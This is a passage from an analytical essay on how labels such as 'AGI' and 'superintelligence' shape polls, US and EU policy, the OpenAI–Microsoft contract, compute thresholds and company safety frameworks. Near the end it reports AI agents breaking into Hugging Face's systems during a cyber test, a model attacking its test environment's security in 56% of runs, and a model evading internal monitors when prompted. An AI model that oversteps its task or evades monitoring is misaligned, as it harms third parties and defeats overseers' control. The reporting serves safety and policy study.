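The participants were also unusually careful readers. They were paid $16.50 and knew they would be asked questions about each article, while someone who skims a headline sees little besides the label. Excluding people who failed the comprehension test removed some of the least attentive readers, but it affected the two groups unequally. Of the 200 people who read plainly worded articles about language models, 38 failed, compared with 25 of the 200 who read versions with human-like wording. That difference may be chance, but it may also mean that plain wording is harder to follow,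 which would be a drawback of replacing every "the model learns" with a passage about encoded patterns.

### When a name has room to work

Single words affected people in the earlier studies, while thousands of words of human-like phrasing had little effect in Hou and colleagues' experiment. One explanation is that people rely on a name when they know nothing else about a system. Suppose people rate a system's ability out of 100 by averaging the impression its name gives with whatever else they know, and one name suggests 80 while another suggests 60. With no other information, the ratings differ by 20 points. If people also read detailed evidence that suggests 70, and give it nine times the weight of the name, the ratings become 71 and 69.

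Both language-model packets contained evidence of that kind. Readers of both the human-like and the plain versions learned that OpenAI's o1 model had scored 83% on a mathematics olympiad qualifying exam, compared with 13% for earlier models. The 89% of participants who had used a chatbot could also draw on their own experience.

| Study | People | What varied | Perceived ability or independence | Trust or liking |
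|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues | 397 and 622 | Ten terms for decision software | Perceived complexity changed | "Statistical model" trusted more than "artificial intelligence" |
| Ragot and colleagues | 552 | Terms related to AI | – | "Computers" preferred to "robots" |
| Chacon and colleagues | 568 | "Algorithm" or "chatbot" | – | More people followed the "algorithm" |
| Shank and colleagues | 59 | 25 technology labels | Advanced labels 0.86 higher, on a scale of 0 to 4 | Advanced labels 0.63 lower, on a scale of −4 to 4 |
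| Hou and colleagues, language-model packets | 337 | Human-like or plain articles | Inconclusive | No effect on wanting an AI doctor |

This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. The studies also differ in other ways. Three date from before ChatGPT, when fewer people had used such systems. The single-word studies changed the name of the system, while Hou and colleagues mostly changed the verbs around it. Chacon and colleagues' result fits the explanation less well, because the name still mattered even though participants had a specific task and a piece of advice to judge.

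No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some readers to see the words "AGI" or "superintelligence" and others a neutral phrase. A good experiment would have four groups, each reading an announcement that uses either "AGI" or "a new AI system", with or without a page of test results. It would ask separately about ability, trust and regulation. If about 60% of people support a regulation, the experiment would need roughly 1,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in support. Hou and colleagues had fewer than 200 people per group.

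### The word "reasoning" and the sight of it

Hou and colleagues' articles about language models come closest to testing the label "reasoning model". The human-like version introduced o1 as one of a series of "reasoning models" that spend more time "thinking", while the plain version described a more in-depth computational process. But the researchers also changed many other phrases, and the plain version still mentioned the model's "enhanced reasoning functions", so readers of either version would have learned that OpenAI was promoting the model's ability to reason.

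Other researchers have varied whether people see a model's written reasoning. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants made decisions with an AI's advice. In one phase, they knew they had a relevant piece of information that the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw only its advice and 81.7% when they also saw extensive reasoning. A brief explanation raised agreement almost as much, to 81.3%, so people were not simply responding to a more thorough argument.

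*Watching AI Think* (2026) describes a similar experiment with chatbots that discussed people's habits or feelings. Participants saw a chatbot as trustworthy and competent when its visible thinking drew on expertise, and as warm when the thinking was emotionally supportive. They found a chatbot with no visible thinking unengaging and felt it made little effort.

These effects come from what users see on the screen, so they can't show what the label alone does. They do show one way users can come to trust a "reasoning" product more than they should, since a model's written steps can leave out what influenced its answer.

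### Polls about superintelligence

Most of the evidence on support for regulation comes from polls, which rarely isolate the effect of a label. In autumn 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers "Expert-level AI" and "Superhuman AI", terms close in meaning to "AGI" and "superintelligence". According to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 57% of respondents thought that companies should never develop expert-level AI or should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, and 64% thought the same of superhuman AI. The share who chose "never" was 17% for expert-level AI and 30% for superhuman AI.

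That rise can't be attributed to the label alone, because every respondent also read a description of each kind of AI, and the second description gave it much greater abilities. In the descriptions, critics warned of "significant risks" from expert-level AI and "extreme risks" from superhuman AI. Respondents also read that many researchers thought the step from one to the other might take only months or weeks.

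In the poll, 79% of people who scored well on a quiz about current AI capabilities considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. This is some evidence against the idea that people fear superhuman AI because they know little about AI. But people earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so the quiz partly selected people who were already worried.

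About half of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years, and half expected superhuman AI within five. In 2025, those dates would have looked like the product of hype compared with most expert surveys. After the progress of 2026, several serious forecasters expect similar dates.

Many people may first see the word "superintelligence" in the questionnaire. In a US poll by the research firm Public First, 44% said they had not known that leading AI laboratories were trying to build superintelligence, and 23% thought it was a good idea to try. These respondents are in much the same position as someone who sees only a label, so the pollster's description probably has a large effect on their answers.

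Polls published since the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 find wide support for caution, whether or not the headline result names superintelligence:

- Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports support for a bill that would also ban superintelligence.
- Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that more than half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI.
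- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.
- Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers the same AP-NORC poll.

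These results make it unlikely that the word "superintelligence" is the main reason the public supports regulation. But the gap between 64% and 68% doesn't measure the word's effect, because the polls asked different groups different questions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

In April 2023, a randomised YouGov poll asked three groups whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% among people given no background, 61% among those given an argument in favour, and 60% among those given arguments on both sides. Opinions on a specific policy may therefore be fairly stable even when people know little about the technology. But the poll described AI the same way to every group, so it did not test whether labels affect support.

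Answers to general questions about AI are less stable. GovAI, an AI governance research group, warns in *What does the public think about AI* that survey results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. People also differ over what "AI" means. The FrameWorks Institute found public understanding so poor that it surveyed 250 people to develop a usable definition before starting the experiments in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026).

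In October 2025, Second Raven asked 500 US adults whether they agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, then used an AI interviewer to find out which effects they had in mind (*What Do People Really Think About AI?*). Half agreed. Among people who had thought only about effects on individuals, such as saving time, 62% agreed, compared with 31% among the 36% of respondents who had also considered society. If the share who considered society rose to 60% and the agreement rate within each group stayed the same, overall agreement would fall to about 43%. That calculation assumes that considering society changes people's answers, but people who already dislike AI may be more likely to think about its effects on society.

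## How do labels enter policy documents?

Officials encounter capability labels in headlines and hear them from witnesses at hearings, company executives, advisory commissions and their own staff. When an official repeats a label in a speech or writes it into a law, it becomes a policy signal, which other officials use to judge how urgent or serious a development is. Such labels are easy to find in policy documents, but their effect on decisions is much harder to show, because a government that wants new data centres or a new committee usually has several reasons.

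### The Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings

A subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the oversight of AI in 2023 and 2024. Leach studied all six, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, such as industry, universities or government, then marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes. Three assumptions kept coming up among industry witnesses, and senators repeated them:

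- AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that its tools might one day help to cure cancer, and added that current systems could not. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more.
- Nobody can stop AI. William Dally of Nvidia said the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen."
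- American AI carries American values, so heavy regulation would help China. An executive at IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses and not of the technology itself. Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that strengthens open markets and democracy.

Leach argues that senators often dropped the qualifications in what they heard. Blumenthal, for example, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". But Senator Dick Durbin, Leach's next example, kept the qualifications, saying he had "heard of the potential" of AI and that drug companies "could" use it to find treatments. Blumenthal's remark about a pause is also weaker evidence than Leach suggests. He compared AI to a gold rush with too few law enforcers, which sounds like a complaint about missing rules.

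Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the paper's own list places eight of the 21 witnesses solely in that industry and three more partly in it, which is about half. Leach gives examples instead of counts, so readers can't tell how common each assumption was or whether academics shared it less often. The largest figure came from an academic, Russell. Leach also assumes that language models only copy patterns in their training material, which is hard to defend after the mathematical proofs of 2026. The study is good evidence that senators and companies described AI in similar terms. It doesn't trace any of those terms into a bill, and some senators may have held these views before the hearings.

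### A "Manhattan Project-like" programme

An advisory commission can turn one member's idea into a formal recommendation. Congress created the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

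The Commission had heard 59 witnesses that year, but the AGI proposal came from one of its own members, Michael Kuiken. He cited no test of any AI system, but told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to get there first. He had urged his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the US government had it than China's.

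In its definition of AGI, the Commission wrote that such systems are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system exactly as good as people in every domain would meet the first part of this definition but not the second. The second part is closer to what most writers call superintelligence.

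The choice between the two halves would hardly affect the first purchases, because a programme would need chips and data centres under either one. The Commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, which puts a defence programme's orders ahead of others.

The definition matters much more to the case for racing. A machine that only matched people would be hugely valuable, but a country that built one a year later might still catch up. Kuiken's argument depends on something like a machine that surpasses every expert, including at designing weapons and at AI research, because the first country to have one might stay ahead.

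The definition of AGI also determines when the programme would be finished. The original Manhattan Project had an unmistakable result, a bomb that exploded. Companies had already built AGI by 2025, without any such programme, if the term means outperforming people at many cognitive tasks, but nobody has built it yet if it means surpassing the best human minds at everything.

The Commission can only advise Congress. Its report shows that 12 commissioners found AGI a persuasive reason for a large programme, but a recommendation alone doesn't show that Congress spent anything because of it.

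### The Pentagon's planning committee

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year to set policy for the armed forces. Section 1535 of the act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, orders the Secretary of Defense to create a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence" four times without defining it, although it does define "innovation ecosystem", which it uses once.

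Senator Mike Rounds had proposed a very similar committee in July 2025 in a bill that did define AGI, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025). The bill and the law differ in how much depends on the AGI label, but they have the same deadlines and co-chairs and almost the same list of members, so they probably share an origin.

| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
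| Meaning of AGI | Systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | Not defined |
| What to plan for | AGI | Systems more advanced than any existing ones, including AGI |
| Strategy | Adopting AGI | Adopting, governing and overseeing "advanced or general purpose" AI |
| Money | Options such as purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Broad needs for funding, staff and infrastructure |
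| Human control | "Ethical and policy guardrails" | Guardrails, plus an assessment of whether people could override the AI |

The committee's planning would be much the same if Congress deleted every mention of AGI, because the law covers any system more advanced than existing ones. A different definition of AGI would change one part of the committee's work, the assessment of whether America's adversaries are pursuing or developing it. China's best models arguably qualify if AGI means a system that outperforms people at many cognitive tasks, so the committee should then describe a capability that a rival already has. If AGI means a system that surpasses every expert, it should be described as a future risk.

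The financing options would have mattered to AI companies, and they disappeared along with the definition. That doesn't show that the label led to the options, since lawmakers drop expensive ideas for many reasons.

Descriptions of the section emphasized the AGI label more than Congress had. DefenseScoop put AGI in the headline of *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), published while the NDAA was still before Congress. The section did not define AGI, so the reporter used IBM's definition, in which AGI can match or exceed people "across any task". That is stricter than the definition in Rounds's bill, which refers to "most cognitive tasks".

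In *The NDAA*, a more careful legal commentary, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) twice write "AGI" where the law has "general purpose" AI, a common term for models already on sale. Anyone who read only their summary would conclude that Congress had ordered a strategy for adopting AGI. Rounds had proposed such a strategy, but Congress did not enact it. Small changes of wording can matter because congressional staff depend on summaries of this very long act, such as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

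The law clearly requires planning, but its effect on the Pentagon is much less certain. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget and required it to meet only once every three months. It might meet just three or four times before its report is due. By 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline for creating the committee, no public document showed whether it existed, though the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce that. Senator Jim Banks had written to the Secretary in March asking for a staff briefing on the plans.

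### "Human reasoning" and the EU budget

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, used a different label, "human reasoning", and her claim about it became firmer within three months. In Paris in February 2025, she said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). In May, she recalled that officials had once thought this would happen around 2050, and said, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). She didn't explain what approaching human reasoning would involve.

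The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, complained that von der Leyen had based the claim on statements by company executives, namely Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (The National, 2025). More than 70 scientists asked her to retract the remark, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, not predicting human-level AI the following year. The spokesperson added that responsible planning means "preparing for different scenarios".

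The scientists had a good point about the sentence, since "we expect this to happen" is a prediction and von der Leyen offered no evidence for it. The prediction has turned out to be more accurate than they expected, at least in mathematics, where AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026.

The spokesperson had a good point about the decision. Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible EU budget, because officials fix 90% of the current one in advance and can move less than 4%. She also mentioned war, trade disputes and natural disasters. Her AI example requires only that nobody can predict AI several years ahead, so it holds under any definition of human reasoning, and her argument holds even without it.

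The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) proposes "AI gigafactories", data centres with more than 100,000 advanced processors each, compared with at most 25,000 in the EU's existing AI supercomputers. It justifies them partly by predicting that the next generation of models will bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as handling "highly complex and diverse tasks, matching human capabilities". The passage gives no test for whether a model has matched human capabilities.

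The Commission hoped to raise €20 billion for up to five gigafactories. Von der Leyen had already announced that figure in Paris in February, so the sentence about AGI in the April plan can't have caused the decision. The belief behind that sentence may have caused it, because she also talked about human reasoning in the Paris speech.

One argument for the gigafactories is weaker if intelligence means learning new skills efficiently, as François Chollet proposes, because a data centre four times as large would not obviously produce it. But the Commission also wanted to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology and support research in fields such as health care, and those reasons don't depend on AGI.

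### Company priorities

Critics of these documents think that talk of AGI brings companies' priorities into government. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) argues that the Action Plan turned executives' speculation into policy. Shrishak works for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and signed the letter to von der Leyen. The paper also quotes a speech in which a German minister, Karsten Wildberger, endorsed Huang and said that machines now surpass humans in intelligence.

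Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, argues that if nobody says what AGI is, a company can present almost any improvement as a step towards it, and officials can't tell whether public spending is producing progress. Salvaggio adds that the hope of AGI gives officials an excuse to postpone hard decisions, for instance by accepting higher energy use now in the belief that AGI will solve climate change later. Salvaggio also argues that few people outside the field help to set the goal, and that trade unions have had little say although most descriptions of AGI involve transforming work.

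Salvaggio's best example is the journalist Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. During the interview, the definition of AGI shifted from a system that could do anything a person can do at a computer, but better, to an "extraordinarily capable" system, then to one that exceeds human abilities in some cases, and finally to one that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs. Listeners therefore heard several different accounts of what the government was preparing for.

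Salvaggio also cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey came out in early 2025, so it is weak evidence of what researchers expect after the progress of 2026. In the same survey, 77% preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. This result is less dated because it concerns priorities rather than predictions.

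The critics are less convincing about spending and electricity use. Shrishak and Birhane point to a €7 million generative AI project for the Commission's own staff, and to nearly €200 million the Commission spent on cloud services between 2020 and 2024. They add that data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. Most of this spending would probably have happened even if nobody in Brussels had mentioned AGI, because the Commission was paying for cloud services long before von der Leyen's speeches, and data centres also run ordinary websites and business software.

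Evidence that AGI talk diverts attention from present harms is also mixed. The AI Now Institute has long made this complaint, and Leach says senators neglected current problems such as automated scams against older people. But two of the six Senate hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, which are present concerns, and Lawfare notes that many of the defence act's nearly two dozen AI provisions deal with current systems. None of these critics tests the claim directly, which would mean comparing the time or money that a legislature gave to present harms before and after AGI became a common topic, and checking whether other subjects could explain the change.

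### The case for planning early

Officials who expect a large change in AI need some word for it, and they may have to start work before experts agree on a definition. ARI, an advocacy group that counts section 1535 among its policy victories, argues that preparing for future risks "requires planning and leadership today". Basumallik and colleagues think the committee could make the Pentagon do planning it would otherwise neglect, but could also turn into a box-ticking exercise.

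Governments work slowly, so waiting to act can leave them far behind AI development. Under the same act, the Pentagon has until January 2028 to finish assessing the major AI systems it already uses, while companies release new models many times a year. AGI still has no agreed definition, so if officials had decided in 2025 to wait for one, they would have added to the delay.

The precision officials need depends on how much they are about to spend. Suppose a planning committee costs $5 million, and there is a 10% chance of an advance in AI that would cost an unprepared military $2 billion. If planning would reduce that loss by 5%, it would save $10 million on average (0.10 × 0.05 × $2 billion), which justifies the committee's cost whether or not the advance counts as AGI.

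To break even, a $20 billion programme with the same 10% chance of being needed would have to bring $200 billion in benefits if the advance came. Nobody can judge whether that is realistic without knowing what the machine would do. A vague label therefore matters much less in section 1535 than in the Commission's proposal for a new Manhattan Project.

The Pentagon committee could still supply the definition that Congress left out. Its report is due on 31 January 2027, and the law requires the Deputy Secretary of Defense to publish the unclassified part.

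## Do labels move risk thresholds and legal triggers?

The Pentagon's committee may define AGI, but its definition won't require any company to pay money or file paperwork. Some other documents attach consequences to crossing a threshold. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft used "AGI" as the threshold. Lawmakers in the European Union and California chose an amount of computing, and AI companies' own safety policies rely on tests of what a model can do.

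### The OpenAI–Microsoft AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement through OpenAI's later announcements. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. The only public guide to when that would happen was the definition of AGI in the OpenAI Charter, which doesn't specify how to measure "economically valuable work" or who should measure it.

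OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed on a financial test for AGI, which was easier to measure. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. That test hardly measures ability. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising with a mediocre chatbot, while a system that could do any job would not qualify if its owner sold it at cost. Because the wording referred to the ability to generate profits, deciding whether OpenAI had met the test might have required a sales forecast.

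In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced terms that don't mention AGI.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI declares AGI and a panel verifies it | Nobody |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
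| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Where developers can buy access to OpenAI's models | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any cloud |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a total cap |

The October terms had already reduced the label's effect, since Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products even after AGI, but large payments still depended on the label. Suppose that OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft 20% of it. If the panel verified AGI at the start of 2028 instead of the start of 2031, OpenAI would save three years of payments, or $30 billion. That sum could therefore have depended on how the panel interpreted "most economically valuable work". Under the April terms, the same verdict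 would save OpenAI nothing, because the payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

Willison inferred from that phrase that the clause was no longer in effect, and Greg Brockman confirmed this at the Astra briefing in September. Siegler writes that not even Microsoft and OpenAI could agree on a definition of AGI, but their contract contained one, and in February 2026 they said that it had not changed. They stopped making payments depend on it.

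While the clause was in force, a remark like Brockman's "I think we're there" could have been evidence in a dispute with OpenAI's largest investor. He made it four months after the clause ended, when that was no longer a risk. The timing suggests the clause may have kept OpenAI quiet, but one launch can't show that, because Astra was also a much stronger model than its predecessors.

### Training compute in Europe and California

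The October contract also set limits on computing power for Microsoft's models, which would apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before OpenAI declared it. Lawmakers have used computing power similarly, because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.

The unit is the floating-point operation, a single calculation such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A common estimate for a language model's first stage of training is

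operations ≈ 6 × parameters × word fragments in the training text

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion word fragments of training text therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That puts it above the EU's line of 10²⁵ and below California's line of 10²⁶.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies the label "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" to models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but its developer can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, after considering its size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access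 to tools and number of users. The developer of a labelled model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data for many uses) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. The California Department of Technology says a "large" frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

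California law requires all frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, according to the National Law Review. Large developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law requires developers to disclose their methods but doesn't set a standard for them. Unlike the European Commission, California's officials can't apply their rules to a model that falls below the threshold but turns out to be dangerous.

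In ordinary speech, a frontier model is one of the best in the world, but SB 53 defines it as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The two definitions probably covered much the same models for a while, but they no longer do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Another Anthropic employee clarified that this figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so Anthropic counts operations in much the same way as California.

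The law could therefore fail to cover models that have the world's best scores on some tests. Anthropic may still be covered as a company, since one model above the threshold is enough to make it a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Kaplan's "most" leaves open the possibility that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it. But a developer must publish a report only for its frontier models, and a Claude model below the threshold doesn't legally count as one, however capable it is.

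One reason computing power is an unreliable measure of ability is that developers keep finding methods that need less computing for the same result. Suppose that better methods cut the requirement to a third each year, and that some dangerous ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today. Next year it would take 10²⁶ and no longer exceed California's threshold. After three years it would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and after four it would be below the EU's threshold as well. A fixed threshold that covers every dangerous model this year would cover none of the new ones by then unless developers kept training larger models.

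The other reason is that a model can improve a lot after its first stage of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives some of Kaplan's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after that stage, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Testers used different settings for different models, so small gaps mean little. California does count the computing used in reinforcement learning, but a count of operations can't show how much ability each operation added.

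Critics also object that compute thresholds catch too many companies. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposed US threshold of 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations used for leading models and would burden smaller developers. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened the first claim. If a leading Claude model used 8 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be only eight times below it. Sacks's point about costs still holds for a small company that trains a large but unremarkable model, because it would have the same paperwork as a company with a much more capable one.

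California's Department of Technology must now recommend whether to change the definitions, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). Under the law, the department is to consider whether developers can tell early and easily if they are covered, and whether outsiders can check (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). A compute threshold lets developers tell early and easily, but Kaplan's article gives reason to doubt that outsiders can check reliably. He says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high, so an outside inspector relying on them could have wrongly placed models above the threshold.

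The number is still useful as a first filter. It is easy to apply, and a developer can use it to prepare for safety testing before the model exists. The EU presumes risk above a number but allows exceptions on both sides, which makes better use of it than California's approach of defining the model by the number alone. The November report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions still facing officials who carry out SB 53. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so a poor choice in California could spread.

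### Thresholds in company safety policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that lists dangerous abilities and describes what the company will do if a model has one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. A model at "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at "Critical" could open new ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use different names and thresholds.

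| Policy and level | What the model can do | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Put safeguards in place during development as well as before release |
| Anthropic, 2025 version: CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Protect the model better against theft and block dangerous uses |
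| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version: cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Strengthen security and review a written safety case before release |

A model could reach Google DeepMind's cyber level while staying far below OpenAI's Critical, because helping a skilled attacker is easier than carrying out an attack alone. Google DeepMind's level also depends on conditions outside the model, so if hospitals and power companies improved their defences, the same model might do less harm and no longer qualify. OpenAI's level is closer to a description of ability alone, so it is easier to test in a laboratory but measures risk less directly.

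### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reached its decision on GPT-6 Astra in stages. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. This meant only that OpenAI no longer had enough evidence to conclude that the model lacked them. Acting at that point makes sense if skipping necessary precautions would be far worse than taking unnecessary ones. For example, if unnecessary precautions cost $200 million and releasing a Critical model without them would cost $10 billion, precautions are worth taking whenever the model has more than a 2% chance of being Critical.

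On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said that it now believed Astra met the threshold. It described three kinds of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Known flaws may appear in a model's training data, so this was weak evidence about unknown ones.
- OpenAI then built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
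- Experts set Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer when somebody opened a web file. In the operating system, it turned an ordinary user account into one with full control.

The last two results are impressive and directly relevant, but they don't quite match the definition, which requires success against "many" critical systems and with flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI's published examples cover two browser-related targets and one operating system. Someone had to infer, reasonably, that a model able to do this could do the same to many other systems.

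OpenAI also describes the threshold more loosely in its summary than in the definition. The definition says the model works "without human intervention", while the summary says it works "with the right tools and access" and "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed a person to set up its tools and get it unstuck twice a day would fit the summary but arguably not the definition. Headlines changed Brockman's hedged remarks in a similar way by making them firmer, although OpenAI's looser wording favoured caution.

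Because of the classification, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, isolated the systems it used for training, added monitoring, and limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Constantin reports that Sam Altman said the release took longer than the company had hoped.

One delay came from an earlier security incident rather than the threshold. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI later recreated the situation by giving models the hardest tasks from the test and leaving the surrounding security systems open to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted those systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

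Before release, OpenAI had to decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In a test of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten such attempts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would succeed 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further layers of protection, including software that checks requests and staff who respond to new tricks. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to try. People could disagree about whether these results show that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk.

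### A risk finding and an AGI claim on the same day

OpenAI published the safety overview on 3 September, the day Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". It confirms that Astra is the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Neither the overview nor *Path to Astra* uses the term AGI.

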